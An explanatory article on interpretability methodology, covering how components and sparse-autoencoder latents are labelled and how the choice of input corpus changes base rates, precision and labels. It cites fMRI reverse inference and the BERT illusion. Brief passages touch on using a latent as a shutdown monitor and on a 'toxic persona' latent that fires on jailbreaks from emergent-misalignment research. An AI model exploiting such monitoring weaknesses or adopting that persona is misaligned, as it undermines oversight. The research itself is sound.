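# Choosing the input distribution that sets base rates for a network component

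## How a network component gets a label, and where base rates come in

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks. In language models, much of this work matches parts of a model with the things they respond to. Researchers report, for example, that one part "detects" the Golden Gate Bridge and another detects bugs in code. Such claims are based on how often the part is active when the thing is in the text and how often it is active when the thing is not. Both frequencies depend on which texts the researcher ran, so the same part can get one label from a set of web pages and another from a week of users' requests.

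### Tokens, activations and components

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates that list using the tokens before it. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. A component is any part of the network whose activity a researcher can measure as a number. The obvious example is a neuron, a single unit inside a layer. An attention head, which carries information from one token to another, also counts if a researcher chooses a number to summarise its output.

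Neurons proved hard to describe. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found that one neuron in a small one-layer transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also showed that training can favour a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Suppose a single neuron either fires or stays silent, and four equally common kinds of text each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model gets that kind right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two options, and the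 average loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7.

The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations with a few active units out of many. Its first layer computes f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i) for each unit *i*, where x is the list of activations at a token, w_i and b_i are the learned weights and offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Its second layer reconstructs x from these values. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the units, which pushes most units to exactly zero on most tokens. Each unit is called a latent, or in many papers a feature.

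In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each of them fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest, the average latent was therefore active on less than one token in 100,000. Since a latent is normally inactive, even a low rate of irrelevant firing can produce far more activations than relevant firing does.

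### From strong activations to a label

To label a component, researchers usually run a large corpus of texts through the model, record the component's activation at every token and pull out the texts where it was strongest. A person or a second language model then reads those texts and writes a short description of what they have in common, which becomes the label. If the strongest texts contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", as in an example from *DECODE* (2026), the label is mathematics. Texts containing "freind" and "recieve" would lead to the label typos.

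For years people labeled components by hand, which does not scale to large models. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the procedure in three steps. GPT-4 was first given text sequences with the neuron's activations and proposed an explanation. It then simulated how a neuron with that explanation would behave. Finally, the label was scored by how well the simulated activations matched the real ones. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

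Later work kept the same basic procedure but changed which texts the labeller reads. For *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 labelled each latent from the 15 responses that activated it most. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as typical to sample documents from across the latent's whole activation range. The choice matters because the texts that activate a latent most strongly are more alike than the rest. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and similar bridges. A latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. A label written from only the top 20 texts can therefore miss what the latent responds to more weakly.

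Some prompts also show the labelling model texts on which the component did not activate. The prompt printed in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this and adds that the concept is "not present in these texts". That instruction assumes that the component always activates when its concept is present, which is the point in question.

A label obtained in this way is a hypothesis. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that it rests entirely on activations over large text samples and does not show whether the latent influences the model's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers warned that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it describes a correlation. Labels can also do poorly on familiar kinds of text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model labelled the 100 most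 important latents in an SAE for Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and a second model used the labels to tell activating texts from random inactive ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labels from a standard SAE averaged 0.551. When the two models swapped roles, the average was 0.669, so the score depended partly on which model wrote the labels and which one judged them.

### The rates, and the rule that connects them

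Judging a label requires several rates, all of which depend on what counts as firing. A component fires on a token or a text when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. For a latent, the natural threshold is zero. Many neurons' activations hover around small values all the time, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for them and report it.

Calculating the rates also requires an input distribution, which specifies the texts that the counted inputs are drawn from and how often each occurs. In a hypothetical example, a researcher draws 10,000 passages from some distribution, and 200 of them mention a bridge. A latent labeled "bridges" fires on 180 of those 200 and on 98 of the other 9,800.

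| Rate | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | share of all inputs on which the component fires | 278 of 10,000, or 2.78% |
| Prevalence | share of all inputs that contain the concept | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
| Hit rate | share of inputs with the concept on which the component fires | 180 of 200, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | share of inputs without the concept on which it fires | 98 of 9,800, or 1% |
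| Precision | share of firings on which the concept is present | 180 of 278, or 65% |
| Likelihood ratio | hit rate divided by false-alarm rate | 90 |

Terms vary between papers. The hit rate is also called sensitivity or recall. "Base rate" can mean how often the component fires (the firing rate) or how often the concept occurs (the prevalence). The most confusing term is "specificity", which Templeton and colleagues use for something close to precision, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of concept-free cases in which a test is negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. The invented latent has a specificity of 99% in the medical sense and 65% in Templeton and colleagues' sense.

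Precision follows from the other rates by Bayes' rule, and the derivation is only a matter of counting the same inputs twice. The share of all inputs that both contain the concept and make the component fire equals prevalence times hit rate. It also equals firing rate times precision. Setting the two equal gives

precision = (prevalence × hit rate) / firing rate.

In the example that is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.0278, or 65%. The denominator is not a free-standing fact about the component, though. Firings come from inputs with the concept and from inputs without it, so

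firing rate = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

When a concept is rare, 1 − prevalence is close to 1, so multiplying the false-alarm rate by it in the sum barely reduces that rate. Here, a false-alarm rate of only 1% produces 98 of the 278 firings, more than a third. If bridges were rarer still, the latent's precision would fall even if the latent behaved exactly as before on each kind of passage.

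The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the concept is present after a firing equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With prior odds of 2 to 98 and a likelihood ratio of 90, the odds after a firing are 180 to 98. The likelihood ratio measures how much one firing should change the estimate that the concept is present, and it does not depend on prevalence. But the hit rate and false-alarm rate used to calculate it still depend on which inputs are chosen. The false-alarm rate is an average over all the texts that lack the concept, and some of those texts are much more likely than others to activate a "bridges" latent. Selectivity, meaning how far a component responds to one concept rather than to others, depends on the inputs for the same reason.

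Labelling work has mostly measured precision. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four chosen latents for agreement with the proposed label, but they found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its label. This hit rate is harder to measure because a procedure that starts from firings leaves out the texts on which the component failed to fire. Moving the threshold does not remove the problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers shutting a model down whenever a "code error" latent fires too much. The latent fires on many things that are not code errors, and a higher threshold would reduce those false alarms but miss real errors.

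### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures local brain activity while people carry out tasks, and the usual experiment supports statements of the form "if mental process X is engaged, then area Z is active". Researchers often reason in the opposite direction, inferring from activity in area Z that the person was engaged in X. This is called reverse inference, and it is deductively valid only if the area is active exactly when the process is engaged. Inferring a concept from a component's firing has the same form. One group scanned rats and saw greater activity in the striatum, a region linked with reward, during pup suckling than during cocaine administration. They concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

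In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack asked how strong such an inference is. He tested a textbook example, in which activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is taken as a sign of language processing. His data came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He counted the comparisons that reported activity within a 20 mm cube around a point that an earlier study had found active in language tasks.

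| | Language study | Not a language study |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, a hit rate of 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3. Poldrack assumed a prior of 0.5, meaning that language was as likely as not before seeing the scan, and obtained a posterior probability of 0.69. By a convention he cites, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a ratio above 10 is strong. Two years later, in *The role of fMRI in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Poldrack (2008) again called the evidence relatively weak, because a wide range of mental tasks will often activate the same region. He thought reverse inference was most useful for suggesting the next experiment.

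The 0.69 depends on a prior of 0.5, which was assumed and not taken from the counts. Language comparisons made up 27% of the database. With that as the prior, the posterior is 166 out of 365, or 45%, so most of the activity recorded in the cube came from studies of something else. Poldrack noted that the prior always depends on the task, and that it will be fairly low in the cases where people most want a reverse inference, because the task was not designed to engage the process. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (Pessoa, 2014) gives 0.69 as the probability of language given activity in Broca's area, without stating the prior, and describes the evidence as weak but better than 50/50. With a 50/50 prior, any likelihood ratio above 1 gives a result better than 50/50. Pessoa's other remark is more telling: Broca's area and language were, if anything, a favourable choice,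 given their long association.

The ratio also changed with the size of the region. A 4 mm cube around the same point gave 4.5 and a 40 mm cube gave 1.7. The higher ratio in the smaller cube is some encouragement for interpretability researchers who moved from neurons to the finer units of an SAE.

### Rates over which inputs?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability with neuroscience and bases its other principles on the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on how the mechanism was measured. Poldrack had to use whatever comparisons other laboratories had published, so his 27% reflected what neuroscientists had chosen to study, and he listed as an open question how the selection of entries biased his estimates. An interpretability researcher is much better off in this respect, able to run any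 text through the model and read every component exactly, but must choose which text to run.

Every rate in the table above is a rate over some set of inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) even defines a concept as a set of data points. Bricken and colleagues asked that a description make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including synthetic or off-distribution examples, which leaves open how diverse the dataset should be and in what proportions to mix its examples. A component can fire more or less than expected on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those behind its label. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on pictures of the bridge.

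The researcher can draw inputs from four sources. Pretraining data is the large body of text from which the model first learned to predict the next token. Deployment traffic is what users and other programs send to the finished model, and its replies. A curated probe set is a collection that researchers choose or write so that each item either contains the concept or lacks it. Activation search uses an algorithm to adjust an input until the chosen component fires strongly. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes this method for image networks, where the resulting pictures are called "deep dreams".

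## Why the same component looks different on different data

A trained component is a fixed function that returns the same number for the same text, whichever corpus the text came from. Two researchers can still run it on different data and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. One corpus may contain more of the concept, and its texts without the concept may contain more unrelated things that activate the component. Both differences change how well a label scores. The choice of corpus can also change the label itself, because researchers usually write it from the strongest activations, which differ between corpora.

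### How common the concept is

A hypothetical latent fires on 80% of the texts that contain its concept and 0.2% of the texts that do not. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.002 = 400, far above the threshold of 10 for strong evidence under the convention Poldrack cites.

Suppose the latent runs on a million texts from a corpus where one text in 100,000 contains the concept. Ten texts contain it, and the latent fires on eight of them. It also fires on 0.2% of the other 999,990, which is about 2,000 texts. Precision is therefore 0.4%, and a researcher who read all 2,008 texts would be inclined to reject the label. In a million texts from a corpus where one in 1,000 contains the concept, the same latent fires correctly on 800 and falsely on 1,998, so precision is 28.6%. In a million-text test set where half the texts contain it, the latent fires correctly on 400,000 and falsely on 1,000, so precision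 is 99.8%.

The likelihood ratio is 400 throughout, so precision reaches 50% when the prior odds are 1 to 400. On any corpus where the concept is rarer than about one text in 400, most firings are false alarms. Many interesting concepts are that rare, surely including a single named bridge in web text.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same effect in S&P 500 futures prices, using a simple detector that records each sudden price move as an economic announcement. The real announcement dates are public, so they could check every firing. They ran the detector on three pools of dates: Federal Reserve meetings, all of which had an announcement; the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had a jobs report; and business days 6 to 16 of each month, 10.5% of which had an inflation release. Precision was 100% on the meetings, 91% on the Fridays and 18%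 on the business days. Averaging the results for meetings and Fridays would have given an estimate of about 95% for the business days. Bayes' rule, with the business days' own prevalence and hit rate, gave 17.7%, compared with a measured 18.3%.

The detector scored 100% on the Federal Reserve's calendar, but every date in that pool had an announcement, so false alarms were impossible and a detector that fired at random would have scored the same. By the paper's calculation, the detector's false-alarm rate was about 36%. Its hit rate on the business days was about 66%, so the likelihood ratio was roughly 1.8, which is weaker evidence than activity in Broca's area gave for language in Poldrack's data. A probe set in which every item contains the concept can't reveal false alarms either.

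### What the other texts are

The likelihood ratio does not depend on prevalence, but reporting it alone is not enough, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate used to compute it can also change between datasets. Huang and colleagues come close to recommending the ratio alone when they write that these two rates transfer from one pool to another, while precision does not. This worked tolerably well for their detector, though their counts imply a hit rate of 90% on the meeting dates and only 66% on the business days. For a component that reads text, changes in the false-alarm rate are the bigger concern.

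The concept-free texts behind that rate differ enormously. If they fall into groups, then

false-alarm rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the concept-free texts × firing rate within the group).

Suppose the invented latent fires on 0.1% of concept-free prose and 5.1% of concept-free code. In a corpus where code makes up 2% of the concept-free texts, the false-alarm rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5.1%, or 0.2%, which gives the likelihood ratio of 400 described above. If a company deploys the model mainly to programmers, and code makes up 38% of the concept-free traffic, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.62 × 0.1% + 0.38 × 5.1%, or 2%. The hit rate is still 80%, so the likelihood ratio drops to 40.

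| Prevalence of the concept | Precision with 2% code (ratio 400) | Precision with 38% code (ratio 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern in the bottom row is general. When half the examples in a test set contain the concept, a tenfold rise in false alarms barely changes the share of firings that are correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the same rise turns a latent that was usable as a filter into one whose firings are wrong 96% of the time.

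The latent's likelihood ratio is 800 among prose texts and about 16 among code texts. The 400 and the 40 are both averages, weighted by how much code was in the data. A likelihood ratio therefore doesn't depend on how common the concept is, but it does depend on the mix of texts that lack the concept. A reader who knows only that the ratio was 400 on web text cannot work out the precision on their own traffic, even if they know how common the concept is there. With separate false-alarm rates for prose and code, they could reweight the two groups to match their traffic.

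Real latents give false alarms more often on some kinds of text than on others. The transit infrastructure latent of Templeton and colleagues fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about through-holes, so it would presumably give fewer false alarms on newspaper articles than on repair manuals. The hit rate is also an average, taken over all the forms in which a concept appears. A latent for bugs in code might catch most of them in Python and few in Fortran, so its overall hit rate would depend on how much Fortran was in the sample.

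### Which texts reach the top of the list

So far the label has stayed the same and only its scores have changed. When the label comes from the component's strongest activations, the corpus can also affect the label, in a way that has little to do with these rates.

In a corpus of 200,000 sentences, one kind of sentence can fill the list of the ten highest-scoring sentences if it makes up just 1 in 20,000 of the corpus and nothing else scores higher. Imagine a neuron that returns about 6 on chess commentary, 5 on weather reports, 4 on recipes and less than 3 on everything else. A researcher whose corpus includes ten sentences of chess commentary would label the neuron "chess". Another researcher would label it "weather" if their corpus had weather reports but no chess, and a third would label it "recipes" after using a corpus of cookbooks. Each would see ten sentences on the same topic and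 have no reason to doubt the label.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this happening in a real model. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and it differs from the models behind today's chatbots in that it reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting one token after another. The researchers, who also worked at Google, fed it 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

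- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 passages from Wikipedia that came with a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 random sentences from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

BERT adds a special marker token to each sentence. The researchers used the marker's final-layer activations, a list of 768 numbers, as an embedding, or summary, of the sentence. They call each position in the list a neuron. For a chosen neuron, they sorted the sentences by its value and read the ones with the highest values.

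On the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of a song, such as one by Eric Clapton. On the Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher with only the Quora data would have labelled the neuron "song meanings" with some confidence.

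To find out how common this was, the researchers had people read sets of ten sentences and mark any pattern they saw. Some sets were the ten sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers that has no special place in the network. The rest were ten random sentences from a corpus. Two annotators read each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were strongly activating or random.

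| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The 14% shows that the corpora have their own themes, but those themes are far too weak to account for the 80%. So the patterns in the top-ten lists were real properties of the sentences, but they varied between corpora. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

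That average is based on less data than it seems to be. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but their counts by corpus add up to only 25 sets of sentences. Annotating 25 neurons on all four corpora would have produced 100 sets. Only five of the 25 sets came from Quora, so probably only a handful of neurons could be compared across all four. The contrast between 80% and 14% is much better supported than the exact figure of 2.5.

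The results for random directions may be the most damaging part of the table. People usually take a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences as a sign that the neuron means something. By that test, random directions in BERT's final layer meant as much as its neurons did. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

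### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources: the corpora, the layout of BERT's embeddings and the annotators. The corpora occupy separate regions of the 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding alone with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each corpus. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped 38% of the time, so activation strength alone may not distinguish a song question from a dated event.

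This explains why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. To explain that, the paper distinguishes three ways BERT might represent a concept.

A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along the mathematics direction from any sentence would lead to more and more sentences about mathematics.

A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but that direction tracks the concept only in the region that one corpus occupies. For example, higher activation might reliably indicate more mathematical content among Quora questions but not among sentences from novels.

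A **local concept** is a cluster in activation space with no corresponding direction. For example, sentences about mathematics sit close together, but no direction leads to more of them. A neuron's ten top-activating sentences can all fall inside this cluster, and so all be about mathematics, even though the neuron does not encode mathematics.

Labeling a neuron "detects mathematics" without naming the data implies that the concept is global, but a top-ten list from one corpus is consistent with all three kinds of concept.

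To look for global and dataset-level directions, the researchers used words as stand-ins for concepts, taking 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each pair of neuron and token, they sorted the sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups and checked whether the token became steadily more or less common from the weakest group to the strongest. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so 1.7% of pairs would pass by chance. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs passed. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, roughly one in fourteen of those that passed in a typical single corpus.

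The 1.9% is higher than the roughly 0.5% expected if the corpora were unrelated, which is the product of the four single-corpus shares. So BERT does seem to have some global directions. But the tokens that most often passed were quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that these directions concern grammar more than subject matter. A relation found on one corpus will usually fail on at least one of the others, and it can even reverse. For the novels and the question-answering passages, 7.4% of pairs were steady in both corpora, but only 5.9% rose in both or fell in both, so the rest must have risen in one and fallen in the other. For the two corpora taken from Wikipedia, the figures were 10.9% and 10.7%, so relations mostly kept the same direction when the data was similar.

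The evidence for local concepts is weaker. If a neuron's top ten sentences come from a cluster, they should be similar overall, not only in how strongly they activate the neuron. The researchers compared how similar the top ten were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space, and turned the overlap into a score from 0 to 1. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but not for either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone (p = 0.064 and 0.090). The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from clusters, but with scores so close to zero, "partly" would be safer than "mainly".

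A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places. These outliers don't explain the whole illusion, because it remained when the researchers removed this 1%, and also when they removed the farthest 10%.

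The remaining possible explanation is differences between the annotators. The number of patterns that the six annotators found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6. They often disagreed about whether something was a pattern or noise, especially for the random sentences, where the two readers disagreed 38% of the time.

### What carries over to today's latents

The study covered one old model, using one activation per sentence, from the final layer, and ten sentences per set. The researchers looked at two earlier layers only informally. They invited others to repeat the experiment on other models and on the activations of individual tokens, which most current work on latents uses. The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron is therefore not a good estimate for a recent SAE.

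One reply is that narrow corpora cause the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may escape the illusion, partly because it studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and partly because its texts come from the Pile, a large public mixture of text collections. The strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of those collections. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one context, such as ordinary prose. A mixed corpus helps because a pattern that spans several collections is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But the list of top examples still contains only those that score highest, so in the invented chess example, a mixture of all three corpora would give the label "chess" and leave out weather and recipes.

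Latents should be less prone to mislabelling than BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every corpus has a top ten, even when none of its sentences relate to what the neuron encodes. A latent is zero on most tokens and may never fire on the wrong corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual Apertus-8B, on 10,000 short snippets from each of four sources: the Pile, cleaned web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired on at least one source, 190 fired on all four, as did 189 of 264 for Apertus. More than a quarter of these latents were therefore silent on at least one source, and a researcher using only that source would have had no examples to mislabel.

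They then had a language model label each latent separately for each source, using up to ten of the snippets that activated it most strongly. They measured how similar the labels were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| What the researchers changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of the label | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Which strong snippets the labelling model read, same source | 0.89 | 0.88 |
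| The labelling model | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The source of the snippets | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Switching to another corpus changed the labels more than drawing different snippets from the same corpus did, and about as much as using another labelling model. The changes don't seem as drastic as a label going from songs to air battles. But a similarity of 0.84 is hard to interpret, because such measures tend to give even unrelated short descriptions fairly high scores.

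The scores of the labels varied much more. In one test, a second model used the label to tell activating snippets from others. van der Ben and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from lasting differences between latents. When this share is low, a latent's score is a poor guide to how it would score on a repeat test. Across the four sources the share was 15% for Pythia and 41% for Apertus, both under the 50% below which they consider reliability poor. But drawing different snippets from the same source also gave low shares, of 18% and 7%. Much of the disagreement between corpora could therefore be noise from having so few snippets, rather than another case of the BERT illusion. They make the same point about the Pile and cleaned web text, which are too alike for real specialisation to explain why their scores disagree. Their study covers one layer in each model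 and at most 267 latents per comparison, and it always used the same model as the judge.

A sparse latent can still mislead. If a corpus never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the ten examples that most strongly activate Templeton and colleagues' bridge latent would be about other monuments, which activate it more weakly than the bridge does. The natural label would then be something like "famous landmarks".

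One response is to read further down the list of a component's strongest activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a component's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. A neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI's earlier work had described as possibly responding to a single concept fired on quantities and time periods, on personal experiences and opinions, and on indefinite articles. The method always makes five clusters, so a component that needs only one description still gets five, and a reader has to notice that they are alike. The descriptions also vary in quality. In tests on GPT-2 XL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, while all five together averaged 0.65. Descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65 and 0.52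 on the same two measures, so picking the best of five raises the score of any set of descriptions. All of the excerpts came from a single corpus of web text, so they cannot show what the component does on other data.

A component's strongest activations can differ between corpora and still fit a single label. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a latent in an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On pretraining documents, the latent activated most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. On a public collection of real chats, it activated most strongly on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules, and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. Each list alone would suggest a different label, but the paper proposed one that covers both, "toxic persona". The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the documents were run through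 the model before its chat training and the chats through the model after it.

Joining two lists under a broader label is also risky because almost any two lists have something in common if the label is vague enough, and an even vaguer label can cover each new corpus. The toxic persona label has more support because the authors derived a prediction from it and checked it on other prompts. If the latent represents a character, it should fire more on jailbreaks that ask the model to play one than on other jailbreaks. The authors collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that set up a persona. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the latent's peak activation separated these from the harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 and from the other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93. The second comparison is the harder test because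 the other jailbreaks share nearly everything with the persona jailbreaks except the persona.

Other labels have failed when the data changed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that did not generalise to web text.

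## Matching the distribution to the claim being made

The invented latent from the last section had a likelihood ratio of 400 on web text and 40 on programmers' traffic. Both figures are correct, so the choice of corpus depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The first step is to write out the full claim before choosing the inputs. "This latent detects bridges" is too vague to test, because it could mean at least four things.

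| Claim | Inputs to use | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training shaped the component to respond to bridges | The data that trained the model, in the proportions that training used | Hit rate and precision on that data |
| When the component fires in use, the text probably mentions a bridge | Recent deployment traffic, in its natural proportions | Precision |
| The component tells bridges from tunnels | A probe set with passages about each, alike in other respects | Firing rate on the bridge passages against firing rate on the tunnel passages |
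| The component never fires without a bridge | Anything, including inputs from activation search | Whether one counterexample exists |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If a search algorithm finds a nonsense string that makes the latent fire, the fourth claim is false, but the second is unaffected if no user will ever type that string. A precision of 99% on deployment traffic would strongly support the second claim but refute the fourth, because one firing in a hundred occurred without a bridge. The third claim does not cover recipes or chess, so they could activate the latent as strongly as bridges do without contradicting it.

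The proportions of the inputs matter for the first two claims and hardly at all for the others. A probe set can hold 500 bridge passages and 500 tunnel passages, even if the two aren't equally common in the real world, because the researcher calculates each firing rate within its own group. Precision does depend on the balance between the groups, so a value measured on this probe set would not apply outside it.

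Writing the claim first also makes it clear when a researcher later falls back on a weaker one. A researcher who hoped to build an alarm but finds that precision on traffic is 4% can still truthfully report that the latent separates bridges from tunnels, but readers should be able to see that this replaced a stronger claim.

### Why no distribution is correct for every claim

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, the frequency of a property differs between them, and nothing in the case itself determines which class to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most theories of probability face a version of this problem, though it is usually associated with frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. He argues that the theories that avoid it do so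 only by giving no guidance on what to believe. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion, so that every probability is a probability *given* something.

A firing is such a case. Suppose the invented latent fires on a user's Python file, and its concept occurs in one text in 1,000, in code and prose alike. On code, 1.5% of its firings are correct. Across the whole product, where 38% of the concept-free texts are code, 3.8% are correct. If the company pools this product with one that handles as many texts but whose concept-free texts are only 2% code, 6.8% are correct. The firing on the Python file belongs to all three classes, and each percentage is accurate for its class.

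Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949) recommends using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here points to the 1.5%. This is sensible, but it doesn't always settle the choice. Python files from one customer in one week would be a narrower class still, but there may be only four of them. Two equally narrow classes, such as Python files and texts from new users, can also have different rates. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) considers the ideal of a class whose frequency stays the same however it is subdivided. Finite data can't confirm that a class has this property, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the data. The paper argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem but leaves the individual case unsolved. That helps a company that handles a million firings and wants its error rates right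 group by group, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to suspend one user.

The purpose of an inquiry makes some reference classes more suitable than others, but it may not single one out. Suppose a company wants to pause a conversation whenever the latent fires. That purpose rules out web text, balanced probe sets and searched inputs, but it doesn't decide between 1.5%, 3.8% and 6.8%. That choice depends on the information available when the company acts. If it pauses conversations on the firing alone, 3.8% of pauses on this product will be justified. If it can also check whether the text is code, it should use 1.5% for code and 44% for prose, and might well pause only the prose.

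So the reply is mostly right, provided that "purpose" includes who will act and what they will know. Even then, purpose doesn't fully determine the distribution, because last month's traffic has to stand in for next month's. The reply also doesn't help a researcher who has no action in mind and only wants to know what the component is for.

### Two accounts of what a part is for

"What is it for?" is a question about function, and philosophers of biology have two main answers. They recommend different inputs.

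On the selected-effect account, which Ruth Millikan developed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and Karen Neander defended in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts exist now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because only pumping helped ancestors survive. The analogy with neural networks is loose, since ordinary training has no population of competing networks. But a neuron does have its present weights because of how earlier values of those weights affected prediction error on the training data. If that history fixes its function, the researcher should measure on training data, in training proportions. Firing on a kind of text that never occurred in training would then be a side effect, like the thumping. The account also explains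 how a component can malfunction by firing on the wrong thing, since its history sets a standard for what it should fire on.

"The training data" is ambiguous here. A chat model is trained further after pretraining, and those later stages also shape its weights. The sparse autoencoder that defines the latent was trained separately, to reconstruct activations on a corpus its makers chose. It is unclear which of these training processes gives the latent its function, so a researcher who appeals to training should name the one they mean.

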